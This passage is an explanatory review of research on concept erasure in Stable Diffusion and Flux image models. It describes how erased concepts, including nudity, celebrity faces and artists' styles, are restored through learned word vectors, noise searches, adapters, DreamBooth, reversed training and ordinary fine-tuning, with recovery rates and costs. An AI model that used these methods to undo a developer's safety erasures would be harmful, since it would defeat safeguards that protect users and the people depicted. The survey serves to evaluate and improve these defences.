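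With a plain prompt, all six methods look successful. The other tests separate them. UCE and both versions of ESD fit the first account, since a rough sketch from the original model is often enough for them to finish the concept. Gradient ascent fits the second account best. (Learned word vectors gave the same division, with the concept returning in 71% of pictures for UCE and under 1% for gradient ascent.)

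Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also examined what replaced the concept as they strengthened the erasure. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to settle on one substitute, as if the prompt still guided the model toward the concept and the model produced the closest image it could. ESD gave more varied replacements, as one would expect if the prompt no longer guided the model toward anything in particular.

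Avoiding a concept and destroying it seem best treated as two ends of a range, with the most widely studied methods, ESD and UCE, toward the avoidance end. STEREO resists learned word vectors, but the concept returns in a fifth of pictures after the original model runs ten steps. The task-vector method also resists learned word vectors, but it recognisably filled in a masked part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The methods that seem to destroy the concept also do the most damage to everything else, so some of their low scores may reflect a model that draws worse in general. A concept that none of these tests recovers might still return in another test.

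### Starting noise that leads back to the concept

The random noise that a picture starts from influences what the picture shows. If a model can still draw an erased concept, some starting noise should make it do so.

Latent inversion runs the denoising process backwards to find starting noise from which a model would redraw a given picture, such as a photograph of a church. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) applied the technique to models with erased concepts. The models reproduced pictures of those concepts accurately, and the starting noise was not unusual by the study's measure. Many different starting points could also produce the same picture. In one demonstration, ten unrelated pictures led to different noise from which a model erased with ESD reconstructed the same picture of an erased concept, either a Van Gogh or a tench (a freshwater fish).

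*M-ErasureBench* (2025), a set of tests for erasure methods, acknowledges that inverted noise preserves information about the concept, so the noise itself could contain the picture. It runs the inversion with either the erased model or an ordinary model of the same design, and the erased model then generates from the result. The likelihood of the noise is better evidence of where the picture comes from. If a model could redraw churches only from noise that would never occur by chance, the picture would be coming from the noise. Noise that looks ordinary suggests that the model still assigns churches a reasonable probability. Inversion has limited use as a way of restoring a concept because it begins with a picture of the thing.

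More recent evidence shows that an erased concept can return without inversion. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, September 2026) took 200 prompts for nudity and generated one picture from each with a fixed seed. It then set aside the prompts that had already produced nudity and tried the rest with 20 other ordinary seeds, without changing the prompts or the models. Nudity appeared in 7% of these pictures for ESD, 12% for Receler, 22% for MACE and 25% for UCE, compared with 70% for the original model.

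The overall failure rate did not rise with more seeds. For ESD, it was 14% with one seed and about 13% with twenty. But in these tests, a prompt that passed once could fail the next time, so a test with one seed can't show that a prompt is safe. By the formula given earlier, if every prompt failed at the average rate, a 95% chance of at least one failure would take 42 tries for ESD and 11 for UCE. At five seconds per try, that is about four minutes for ESD and one minute for UCE. Actual failure rates vary by prompt, and some prompts may never fail.

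Komaei Koma and colleagues blame the way erasure samples noise. Training draws starting noise at random, and much of that noise wouldn't have produced the concept, so many steps teach the model little. When they focused training on noise that did produce the concept, the rate for ESD fell from 7% to 2%.

### A linear model of resurgence

Fine-tuning changes the developer's weights, and the usual training loss has no term that protects an erasure. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) found that training on unrelated pictures can bring an erased concept back, an effect it calls resurgence, and proposed a simplified model to explain it.

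In their model, the whole denoising network is one table of weights, W. It receives a noisy picture and estimates the noise by multiplication:

xₜ = √α x₀ + √(1 − α) ε,  loss = E ‖W xₜ − ε‖²

x₀ is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and α runs from near 0 (almost all noise) to near 1 (almost all picture). A concept is a set of directions in the space of pictures, the "forgotten subspace". Perfect erasure means that W gives no output in those directions.

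Fine-tuning changes W along the gradient of the loss. Suriyakumar and colleagues derive a minimum for the part of the gradient that lies in the forgotten subspace, and a minimum for the resulting change in the weights there:

gradient ≥ 2 √(1 − α) √γ

change in weights ≥ √(1 − α) √γ / (αλ + 1 − α)

γ measures the overlap between the directions of the fine-tuning gradients and the forgotten subspace. λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures along the forgotten directions, and the expression in the denominator gives the curvature of the loss. Where curvature is low, the loss is like a shallow valley, and the weights travel a long way before they reach the bottom. (The proposition in the paper has an extra factor of 2 in the second bound, which the proof doesn't support.)

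Suppose two coordinates describe a picture, a horizontal one for barns and a vertical one for churches, and a developer has erased the vertical direction. The fine-tuning gradients lie along a line about 6 degrees from horizontal. The cosine of the angle between this line and the vertical is 0.1, so √γ = 0.1. At α = 0.96, the gradient in the church direction is at least 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the fine-tuning pictures vary a lot in that direction, with λ = 1, the weights change by at least 0.02. If they hardly vary, with λ = 0.01, the lower curvature raises this minimum to about 0.40, twenty times as large, even though the overlap is the same.

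The bounds don't quite establish Suriyakumar and colleagues' conclusion that some resurgence is inevitable whenever there is any overlap. γ is a smallest eigenvalue, so it measures the worst-aligned direction, and in more than two dimensions it can be zero even when other directions overlap. When γ is zero, the bounds guarantee only that the change is at least zero.

In the example, a direct calculation shows that the gradient in the church direction is exactly 0.4, ten times the minimum, whatever the fine-tuning pictures show. This is because random noise has a component in every direction, and the network is trained to estimate all of it. An erased network gives no estimate in the church direction, so every training picture, even one of a barn, produces an error there. The gradient doesn't require overlap with the fine-tuning pictures, so in this model overlap can't explain why some sets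 of pictures would start a resurgence and others wouldn't.

A larger change in the weights can also restore less of a concept. Suppose the training continues until the loss is as low as possible. If the fine-tuning pictures vary a lot in the church direction, the network's estimate of the clean picture keeps about 98% of what the noisy picture contains in that direction. If they hardly vary, the weights change more but the estimate keeps only about 20%, because the network has learned to treat almost everything in that direction as noise.

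The theory still supports a more modest prediction, that ordinary fine-tuning disturbs an erasure because nothing in the loss preserves it. Even this depends on assumptions that real networks don't meet. The linear model has no prompt, while ESD-x, UCE and MACE all work through the prompt. The analysis also assumes perfect erasure, treats one noise level at a time, and derives the second bound for a single gradient step of the best possible size. A real concept is unlikely to occupy a fixed set of directions, and real fine-tuning takes many small steps, often through an adapter that limits how the weights can change. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe extending the result to nonlinear models as an open question.

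The theoretical model also cannot explain the largest difference in the paper's own experiments, where unrelated fine-tuning revived far more erased material after ESD than after UCE. The paper suggests that UCE's erasure lasts because it maps a concept directly to a more general one, and that MACE's fine-tuning stage makes it more vulnerable. (The paper describes MACE as also retraining the rest of the image generator, but MACE's developers say it changes only the key and value tables.) This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the experiments rather than the theory.

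### What Proposition 1 proves

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) make a more general argument. Their Proposition 1 covers methods that reduce a concept's probability to zero for a limited set of prompts. Under the proposition, if some small change to the weights and a changed prompt together make that probability greater than zero, the method has not genuinely removed the concept, and minor interventions such as a little fine-tuning can bring it back.

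The first part of this conclusion works as a definition of incomplete erasure, which is erasure that fails under small changes. That standard is sensible and stricter than testing a list of prompts. The second part only repeats the proposition's assumption that some small change revives the concept. The proposition doesn't show that such a change exists for ESD, UCE or any other method.

The result also sets no limit on how much computation restoration takes. It doesn't define a "small" change to the weights, and such a change can be hard to find. It also requires only that the changed model's probability of producing the concept be greater than zero. Diffusion models start from noise that could take any value, so they generally give almost any picture some tiny probability, even pictures of things they never learned. A model that produced the concept once in a billion tries would meet the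 condition, but at five seconds a try, a 95% chance of at least one success would take about 475 years. A proof that restoration takes little computation would have to limit both the amount of training and the number of tries afterwards. Liu and Zhang's evidence that it takes little comes from their experiments, in which light fine-tuning restored erased concepts.

Those experiments are hard to interpret because DreamBooth can also teach a model new subjects. If it restores an erased church, the concept may have been dormant in the weights, or the model may have learned it again from the new pictures. Liu and Zhang touch on this difficulty when they describe a paradox between erasure and personalisation. Telling the two apart would require comparing the effort with what it takes to teach the same concept to a similar model that never had it. The distinction matters to developers because a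 dormant concept is a flaw that a better erasure method might fix, while no erasure method can remove a model's general ability to learn. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants the pictures, since the effort is the same either way.

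## Experiments that restore erased concepts on purpose

Several research groups have tested whether a user who downloads a model with a concept erased could restore it. Their methods range from changing only the prompt to retraining the whole denoising network. Success with a smaller change is stronger evidence that the concept remained in the weights after erasure, though the methods that change more are closer to what a hobbyist would do.

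Two of the main studies use the same ten objects, including a church, a parachute, a chain saw and a tench. The researchers have a model draw each object many times, and the recovery rate is the percentage of pictures in which a standard image classifier recognises the object. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores only 75 to 78%, so a restored model with that score draws these objects about as well as the original.

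### Finding a new word for the concept

Pham and colleagues applied textual inversion, the search for a new word vector, to models with erased concepts, and called the method Concept Inversion. They assumed an attacker who has the weights, knows the erasure method and can find example pictures with an image search. Each object took 30 pictures and 1,000 steps on one A100, and each art style took 6 pictures. They give no running times.

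The researchers tested the seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023. Besides ESD and UCE, these included Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia, which train the model to draw a substitute for the erased concept, and Forget-Me-Not, which trains it to pay less attention to the concept's name. Safe Latent Diffusion and Negative Prompt leave the weights unchanged and steer the model during generation. The table gives the average recognition rate for the ten objects, which was 77.9% for the original model.

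| Method | Object's name, after erasure (%) | Learned word, after erasure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0 | 79.5 |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 |

Ordinary textual inversion failed against the two steering methods, so Pham and colleagues adapted it to cancel the steering. Those two results matter little for an open model because its users can switch the steering off.

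The averages hide large differences between objects. After Forget-Me-Not, a learned word brought back the parachute in 93% of pictures but never the church. After ESD, it produced churches slightly more often than the original model did (87% against 80%), but golf balls in only 29% of pictures, compared with 96% originally. Pham and colleagues looked at a handful of cases where recovery failed and found that some of the models drew badly even when the prompt had nothing to do with the erased concept, so a concept can be hard to recover because the erasure damaged the whole model.

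For art styles, 50 people compared generated pictures with the artist's real works and rated their confidence that the styles matched on a five-point scale. Pictures from the erased models averaged 1.3 when the prompt used the artist's name and 3.7 when it used the learned word. The second score was higher than the original model's, possibly because the search for the word had used the artist's real works as examples. Faces took more effort, with 25 pictures and 5,000 steps. For two film stars, a face detector's average accuracy rose from 8% to 67%, compared with 91% for the original model.

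A user can also change the starting noise without altering the weights. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, kept the ordinary prompt and adjusted the noise, beginning from noise that would redraw a reference picture. Across six concepts, mostly objects, they recovered the erased concept on 94% of prompts for ESD, 86% for UCE and 58% for AdvUnlearn.

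These figures overstate how reliably the method works, because each prompt got 30 pictures and one success was enough. If the tries were independent, a method that worked on 9% of pictures would also reach 94%. The search also uses the original, unerased model, and anyone who has that model can use it directly. The experiment helps show what an erased model can still draw, but it doesn't measure what a real user would have to spend.

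### Training an adapter

Li and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which different methods had erased Van Gogh's style. They drew the training images from 2,000 imitation Van Goghs generated by the original model. Each run took 100 steps with one image per step, so no adapter was trained on more than 100 images. They used V100s, an older data-centre GPU, and don't report the training time.

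The erasure rate is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier did not find the style. After 100 steps, it was between 1.5 and 18.5% for four methods: ESD, UCE, SPM (which inserts small blocking modules) and ConceptPrune (which removes weights that respond to the concept). The result for UCE is less impressive because its erasure rate was only 43.5% before the adapter, compared with 90% for ESD. The test was also lenient, since it counted a picture as a Van Gogh if his name was among the classifier's ten best guesses.

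The erasure rate of CeFlune, Li and colleagues' own method, fell the most, from 99% to 6.5% after 50 training steps and to zero after 100. Yet CeFlune had been the most resistant of nine methods to five attacks that change only the model's inputs. Those attacks succeeded 24% of the time on average against CeFlune, compared with 53% against ESD. A developer who tests erased models only with such attacks could therefore pick the one that training undoes fastest. Li and colleagues suggest that easy restoration may be useful when the reasons for erasing a concept change.

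AdvUnlearn was the exception. It resisted the adapter best, with its erasure rate falling from 92% to 72.5% after 100 training steps. The adapter was added to the denoising network, but AdvUnlearn's protection is in the text encoder, so the training had to work around an encoder that still garbled the artist's name. A user can instead put the original encoder back, which takes no training and makes AdvUnlearn the easiest of these models to restore.

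A user without the original model would have to find real examples, but a few seem to be enough. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, began with six pictures of the erased concept and had the erased model redraw blends of them, which gave 33. They trained an adapter on these for 500 steps, which took about 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for home computers. Their measure of success is the share of the lost ability that the adapter regains:

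score = (restored − erased) / (original − erased)

Each term is the percentage of test prompts for which a classifier detects the concept in the generated image. For example, if the original model draws an object for every prompt, the erased model for 6% of prompts and the restored model for 82%, the score is (82 − 6)/(100 − 6), or 81%. The table gives the published scores for three objects, each tested with 50 prompts.

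| Erasure method | Parachute (%) | Church (%) | Garbage truck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 92 | 75 | 48 |
| SalUn | 85 | 62 | 51 |
| ESD | 81 | 72 | 49 |
| SPM | 65 | 75 | 21 |
| EraseDiff | 52 | 51 | 17 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| ScissorHands | 0 | 2 | 0 |

SalUn, EraseDiff and ScissorHands all retrain the weights, and SalUn and ScissorHands begin by finding the weights most closely tied to the concept. ScissorHands resisted the adapter almost completely, but probably with a large loss of image quality. When Polowczyk and colleagues measured general image quality in models with nudity erased, the ScissorHands version scored 129 on a scale where lower is better and the original model scores 17. EraseDiff scored 233, so neither model is likely to be useful for generating other images.

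More pictures didn't help much. In a test that restored nudity after ESD, two starting pictures gave a higher detection rate than six or twelve, though with worse image quality. Restoration also reduced general quality somewhat, and with six pictures the score on the same scale worsened from 18 to 23. The user can avoid this by unloading the adapter before making other pictures.

An adapter is much faster to use than a search for adversarial prompts, which has to start again for every prompt. Against ESD's parachute model, one such search took about 10 minutes. The adapter took 15 minutes to train and then 6 seconds per picture, so it had taken less time overall by the second picture.

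### Retraining the model's own weights

Liu and Zhang directly changed the weights of the erased models in two ways. They ran DreamBooth for 500 steps on example pictures of the object, but don't report how many pictures they used. They also reversed the sign of ESD's training target, so that about 200 steps of training pushed the model toward the concept instead of away from it. The table gives average recognition rates for the ten objects.

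| Erasure method | Original model (%) | After erasure (%) | After DreamBooth (%) | After reversed ESD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88 | 0.48 | 46.98 | 76.68 |
| UCE | 74.88 | 11.24 | 58.25 | 48.80 |

(The text of the paper gives 59.03% for the last figure, but the ten results in its own table average 48.80%.)

Reversed ESD undid ESD completely, but a user may not be able to do the same. The training target depends on how the concept's name changes a model's noise estimate, and the paper's notation doesn't make clear which model supplies that estimate. The erased model would be a poor choice because ESD has reversed the name's effect, so strengthening that effect would push the picture further from the concept. The method seems to make sense only if the original model supplies the estimate, but an attacker with that model already has what restoration is meant to produce. DreamBooth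 needs only the erased model and some pictures, so its results of 47% and 58% are the better guide to what an outsider could achieve.

Those averages also cover a wide range. After UCE and then DreamBooth, the classifier recognised 98.5% of chain saws, above the original 77%. UCE had barely erased golf balls, leaving 68.5% recognisable, but DreamBooth reduced that to 15%. Retraining on a small set of pictures can damage a concept as well as restore it, and someone who gets a bad result has to try again with other pictures or settings.

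Liu and Zhang used CLIP to score how well pictures matched descriptions of five painters' styles. The average score fell from 0.219 for the original model to 0.093 after ESD, and reversed ESD brought it back to 0.217. The DreamBooth scores are hard to believe because they reach 0.97 for Caravaggio, where the original model scored 0.23, and CLIP scores are rarely close to 0.97. They may come from a different kind of comparison and are best left out of any estimate of how well styles return.

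DreamBooth took an average of 245 seconds and reversed ESD took 369 seconds, each over three runs on one RTX 4090. Liu and Zhang timed only the cassette player, which the original model drew recognisably in 6.75% of pictures. On the ESD model, DreamBooth brought this rate to 5% and reversed ESD brought it to 9.75%, so the timed runs restored an ability the original model barely had. The times are probably about right for the other objects, because the same number of steps takes about as long whatever the pictures show.

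### Restoring a style without any pictures of it

The methods described so far require examples of the erased concept or access to the original model's knowledge of it. In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead tried to restore Van Gogh's style by training only on other styles. Their Diffusion Model Relearning Attack (DiMRA) uses the ordinary training loss and doesn't require the attacker to know which concept the developer erased.

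Yuan and colleagues started with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on 20 kinds of object in 50 art styles. They erased Van Gogh's style with several methods, then continued training on about 19,600 generated pictures in the other 49 styles. About 400 training steps undid the erasure for ESD, Ablating Concepts and EraseDiff. At the peak, Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three predictions for every picture, compared with 2% or less of pictures from the erased models before this training. They report neither the running time nor the hardware.

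An erased style may return during ordinary training because of where erasure leaves the weights. Most methods combine a loss that pushes the model away from the concept with another that preserves its other abilities, which keeps the weights close to their original values. The first loss never converges, so the erased model isn't at a stable minimum. When ordinary training resumes without that loss, the weights tend to move back to their original minimum, which restores the erased style along with the rest of the model's original behavior.

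If this is right, erasure should last better when it runs long enough for the model to settle into a new state. This was true of SalUn, where DiMRA recovered the Van Gogh style in up to 78% of pictures after 1,000 steps of erasure but in no more than 9% after 5,000. Longer erasure hardly helped ESD, where recovery still peaked at 91%. Yuan and colleagues' own erasure method trains the model to draw a substitute style whenever the prompt names Van Gogh. With this method, recovery peaked at 17% after 1,000 steps and 1% after 5,000.

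The original model generated the training pictures, which may have helped pull the weights back toward it and made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Yuan and colleagues argue that an attacker could make similar pictures with the erased model, which can still draw the other styles, but the Van Gogh experiment didn't test this.

An attacker with the original weights can also find out what a developer erased. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the weights after erasure with the originals and search a large vocabulary for the words that best account for the difference. This takes seconds and doesn't require generating images. It reveals which people or subjects the developer was trying to protect, but it doesn't make restoration easier, since the attacker already has a model that can draw the concept.

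### What a restoration costs

At an illustrative rental price of one dollar an hour for the card, DreamBooth's 245-second run would cost about 7 cents, reversed ESD's 369-second run about 10 cents, and Polowczyk and colleagues' adapter 25 cents. At ten times that price, the adapter, the most expensive of the three, would cost $2.50.

Repeated tries add little to the total time. By the cost formula given earlier, an object that returns at DreamBooth's average rate after ESD needs five tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. At five seconds per try, the total is four and a half minutes. The tench, which returned in only 20% of pictures, would need 14 tries, for a total of a little over five minutes. Reversed ESD has a higher recovery rate than DreamBooth but takes about six and a half minutes, because the extra training takes more time than the smaller number of tries saves.

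Like the formula, these sums leave out failed runs and the user's own time, which for a beginner surely costs more than the computing. They also leave out minimum charges. The published runs used settings the researchers had already chosen, and none of the papers records how many attempts it took to find them.

Erasing a concept can take much longer than restoring it. On V100s, Li and colleagues needed 3.5 hours to erase the parachute concept with ESD, 53 hours with AdvUnlearn and 1.4 seconds with UCE. Erasure and restoration were timed on different cards, so an exact ratio would mean little, but a concept erased with a slow method may still be quick to restore.

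### Remaining knowledge or cheap teaching

Liu and Zhang conclude from their results that erased concepts lie dormant in the weights. The speed of a restoration isn't enough to show this. Four minutes seems a short time to learn what a church looks like, but DreamBooth can teach Stable Diffusion an unfamiliar dog almost as quickly. The comparison is imperfect, because a new dog is a small variation on a familiar category and a church is a whole category. The retraining also seems to have taught the model something new about chain saws, since it drew recognisable ones more often afterwards than the original model ever had.

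Concept Inversion avoids much of this problem because it leaves the model unchanged and because textual inversion, the technique it uses, works poorly for things missing from the training data. Pham and colleagues tested this with four film characters. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in Stable Diffusion's training data, while searches for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 found few pictures or none. Textual inversion reproduced Sonic and Miles Morales much better than the other two. The researchers also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving zeros out of one model's training data, and textual inversion drew zeros less well with that model.

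This control supports the view that the erased models retained the objects, but it covers only four characters and one digit, and the researchers judged the results by eye. An unfamiliar costume may also be harder to build from known parts than a church, which a model could assemble from walls, arched windows and a steeple. However, the word vectors learned on erased models also produced Van Gogh's style in the original model. The search seems to have found a description that worked in both models, which would be expected if erasure had removed the link to the name but left the style in place.

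DiMRA provides better evidence, because the training pictures contained no examples of the erased concept. Besides the Van Gogh test, Yuan and colleagues used a small model trained on tiny photographs in ten classes. They erased one class at a time, then trained the model on new, real photographs of the other nine. After 10,000 steps of erasure with SalUn, the erased class reappeared in 28 to 72% of generated pictures at the peak, depending on the class. Photographs of other classes can't have taught the model what a deer or an airplane looks like, so that knowledge must have survived the erasure.

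Polowczyk and colleagues found something similar with nudity. Adapters trained only on pictures of men also restored pictures of women, and vice versa, with a detector's counts close to those for the original model. They distinguish "short-term" from "long-term" forgetting, which roughly match the avoidance and destruction described earlier. An adapter quickly reverses short-term forgetting but not long-term forgetting.

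The second half of this distinction is poorly supported. The paper places AdvUnlearn in the long-term group and attributes its resistance to overwriting, but AdvUnlearn keeps the original denoising network. Recovery was slow because the adapter was working in the wrong part of the model. SalUn's group also depends on the concept, since the adapter regained 8% of the lost ability for nudity and 85% for parachutes. A high or low result from one restoration method is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge is left.

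Without the same tests on a model that never saw the concept, it is reasonable to conclude that ESD and several similar methods leave much of a concept in place, and that when the training uses pictures of the concept, an unknown share of the recovery comes from the model learning it anew with little training.

### Newer architectures

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and the Van Gogh version of DiMRA used a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux work differently. They replace the older denoising network with a transformer, which processes the text and the picture together, and they train it by a method called flow matching, or rectified flow. The noisy latent is a straight-line mixture of the clean latent z₀ and noise ε, and the network estimates the direction from one to the other:

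zₜ = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε,  loss = E ‖(ε − z₀) − v̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

Here t runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise), c is the encoded caption, and v̂ is the network's estimate of the direction. Like the older loss, this one works for any pictures, so there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning should restore a concept less readily, although each step takes more compute in a larger network.

Measurements on Flux are much scarcer. Polowczyk and colleagues applied their adapter to FLUX.1-dev after ESD had erased nudity. The erasure was weak, since a detector still found nudity about 54% as often as in the original model's pictures. With the adapter, it found nudity 94% as often. They also show restored parachutes from Flux that look much like the originals.

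On Stable Diffusion 3, it is harder to find an erasure that works well enough to be worth trying to reverse. Li and colleagues adapted several older methods to that model and tested them on their six concepts. With UCE, the concept was missing from 35% of pictures, compared with 31% before any erasure. ESD raised this to 96%, but ordinary pictures matched their captions noticeably less well. SalUn reached 93% without that loss, so it would be a natural candidate for a restoration test, but Li and colleagues ran their adapter test only on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

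The price of restoring a concept in older models doesn't apply to newer ones. The weights of FLUX.1-dev would fill the memory of the RTX 4090 that Liu and Zhang used, leaving no room for training unless the user compresses them. Polowczyk and colleagues did their Flux work on H100 data-centre GPUs, which cost far more to buy or rent.

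## Experiments in which unrelated fine-tuning brings erased concepts back

Most people fine-tune image models for reasons unrelated to erased concepts, such as imitating a cartoon style or drawing a particular product. Several research groups have tested whether this kind of training accidentally restores erased concepts. If it does, the user doesn't need pictures of the erased concept, which deliberate restoration usually requires. The adaptation time in the cost formula is also effectively zero, because the user would have done the training anyway.

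Someone who fine-tunes a model on harmless pictures can bring erased concepts back without meaning to. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) calls such a person an "unintentional attacker". The same thing could happen at a company that fine-tunes models for its customers. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) points out that such companies screen the training pictures for harmful content, but that this doesn't help if harmless pictures have the same effect.

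Yuan and colleagues restored Van Gogh's style by training on other styles, which is close to unrelated fine-tuning, but they used nearly 20,000 pictures from the original model. Most of the experiments below used about a thousand pictures or fewer, from other sources.

### Ten related concepts in sequence

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained each erased model on ten related concepts, one after another. For "golf ball", the list began with golf clubs, golf tees and driving ranges, continued through tennis balls and frisbees, and ended with yoga mats and piano keyboards. Each concept had 50 pictures, so a full run used 500. The training made eight passes over each set and ran on two workstation GPUs. The paper doesn't give the running time.

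Pictures of golf clubs often contain golf balls, which would have spoiled the test. The researchers therefore instructed the generator, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, to leave golf balls out, and discarded any picture in which a classifier still found one. After training, they asked each model for 100 pictures of golf balls. The table gives the percentage in which a second classifier recognised a golf ball. The original model scored 98%.

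| Erasure method | After erasure | After 4 concepts | After 7 concepts | After 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0 | 34 | 53 | 54 |
| SalUn | 0 | 35 | 53 | 46 |
| SPM | 29 | 65 | 63 | 53 |
| MACE | 0 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| UCE | 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Receler | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Ablating Concepts | 63 | 63 | 95 | 96 |

Fine-tuning on images without golf balls undid about half of ESD-u's and SalUn's erasure of golf balls. Ablating Concepts had not erased much to begin with. With only 100 pictures per test, Receler's rise from 0 to 4% could be chance, but UCE's rise from 1 to 11% is probably real.

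Even UCE's small rise in success rate greatly shortens the time needed to generate a golf ball. At 1%, the formula gives 299 tries for a 95% chance of at least one golf ball, or about 25 minutes at five seconds per try. At 11%, it gives 26 tries, or a little over two minutes.

The same methods gave different results for other concepts. In the model erased with ESD, fine-tuning raised the share of pictures with a recognisable dog from 18% to 100%. With Receler, the share rose from zero to 22% for dogs and from zero to 13% for Van Gogh's style. With UCE, dogs were recognisable in only 5% of pictures after fine-tuning, but Van Gogh's style, which UCE had erased poorly, rose from 31% to 53%.

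### A threshold that hides some failures

George and colleagues count a concept as revived when the model passes two tests at once. The classifier must recognise the concept in at least 30% of pictures, and the average CLIP score, which measures how well the pictures match their prompts, must come within 0.02 of the original model's. If a model never passes both tests at once, they label its erasure robust.

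This rule gives some strange results. After Receler erased nudity, the ten rounds of training raised the classifier's rate from 0 to 61%, compared with 95% for the original model. The CLIP score rose from 0.23 to 0.28, below the threshold of 0.30, so the rule labels Receler "robust". It also labels MACE "robust" for nudity, although the classifier's rate rose from 16 to 70%.

The second test fails here because a CLIP score measures how well an image matches the whole prompt, so a model that draws the erased concept but gets the setting or style wrong can score badly. MACE and Receler both greatly reduced the CLIP score when they erased nudity, and such damage makes a model more likely to count as robust. Someone who wanted the erased content would care about the classifier's result and might not mind a wrong background.

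The rule can also mistake a failed erasure for a revival. If a model passes both tests before any further training, George and colleagues record a revival after zero concepts. Their tables cover 47 combinations of method and concept:

| Label | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Revived during the training | 18 |
| Already past the threshold before it | 10 |
| Robust | 19 |

In 10 of the 19 robust cases, the classifier recognised the concept in more than 30% of the final pictures, and only the CLIP score kept the case from counting as a revival. Three of those ten had also started above 30%. Some erasures held by both measures, so the abstract's claim that erased concepts "will revive" is too broad, but the robust label is too generous for several others.

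A fixed 30% threshold also represents different degrees of recovery for different concepts. The original model drew a recognisable Brad Pitt in only 68% of pictures, so the return to 33% with MACE is about half of its original ability. For golf balls, 33% would be about a third. The before-and-after percentages are therefore more informative than the labels.

### Seven methods and four kinds of content

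Suriyakumar and colleagues tested a wider range of erasures, including 100 celebrities at once, the film character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. They then trained each model on other examples of the same kind, using 25 pictures of each of ten people who were not on the erased list for celebrities, and five pictures each of things such as trout, roses and lobsters for objects.

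The training lasted 1,000 steps and used a LoRA adapter for every method except UCE, for which the researchers retrained all the weights. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an automatic judge found the erased content, before and after this training. SDD, a method related to ESD, trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt.

| Erasure method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
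|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14 → 95 | 0 → 10 | 19 → 99 | 55 → 84 |
| SDD | 56 → 97 | 0 → 10 | 0 → 36 | not tested |
| SalUn | 36 → 94 | 0 → 10 | 83 → 91 | 84 → 87 |
| ScissorHands | 8 → 89 | 0 → 13 | 40 → 100 | 40 → 85 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69 | 0 → 37 | 0 → 100 | 32 → 88 |
| MACE | 4 → 39 | 10 → 27 | 5 → 3 | 28 → 32 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 3 | 65 → 67 |

The celebrity results are the best evidence here that a model retains concepts that seemed to have been erased. Pictures of ten people can't teach a model the faces of a hundred others, so the ESD model must have retained those faces. The golf ball result is less conclusive, because a model that has seen tennis balls and golf clubs might combine features of both into something that a classifier labels as a golf ball.

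A small change after fine-tuning can mean that the erasure was durable or that it had hardly worked in the first place. UCE's figure for celebrities stayed below 1%, a clear success. Its figure for unsafe content also barely changed, but it was already 65% before fine-tuning. SalUn's object erasure had also left most of the objects in place, with large differences between runs. The Iron Man test used only five prompts, so its smaller changes are uncertain.

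UCE's success with celebrities is more impressive because it was given the harder test. When Suriyakumar and colleagues used an adapter on UCE models instead, they found no resurgence. They also retrained only the cross-attention layers, the layers UCE edits, and the celebrities still stayed at or below about half a percent.

The results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 were similar. Fine-tuning raised recognition of the celebrities from 29 to 93% when ESD had erased them and from 0.2 to 0.4% when UCE had. With ESD, the figure for unsafe content rose from 16 to 78%.

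Much shorter training can also bring erased concepts back. In a separate test on a model from which MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps on 250 pictures of other people brought the detector's rate to 12%. With only 50 pictures and 1,000 steps, the rate reached 16%. Suriyakumar and colleagues don't report running times, but at the training speed of Polowczyk and colleagues' adapter, 20 steps would take about half a minute on a home graphics card.

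Erasing more concepts at once made ESD's erasure less durable, which is a drawback for developers who want to remove a long list of people or characters. The number of concepts had no noticeable effect on the other six methods.

### Erased objects that nobody asked for

The tests described so far used prompts that named the erased concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues also checked whether erased objects appeared when the prompt named something else. In their example, MACE had erased cars from a model that could still draw airplanes. After the model was fine-tuned on unrelated pictures, the prompt "A photo of an airplane" produced a car.

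The fine-tuning rarely made erased objects appear in response to prompts for objects the model was supposed to keep. The researchers used 2,000 such prompts and counted those for which an erased object appeared only after the fine-tuning. SDD had the highest average, just under 0.8%. MACE and UCE were at or below 0.4%, ESD was close to zero, and the other three methods had no cases. At such low rates, some cases may be classifier errors.

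Accidentally restoring an erased concept is of little use to someone who wants that concept, but it matters more to users who never wanted it, especially if it is disturbing. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible for the harm when a user's harmless training removes the developer's safeguard, and leave the question open.

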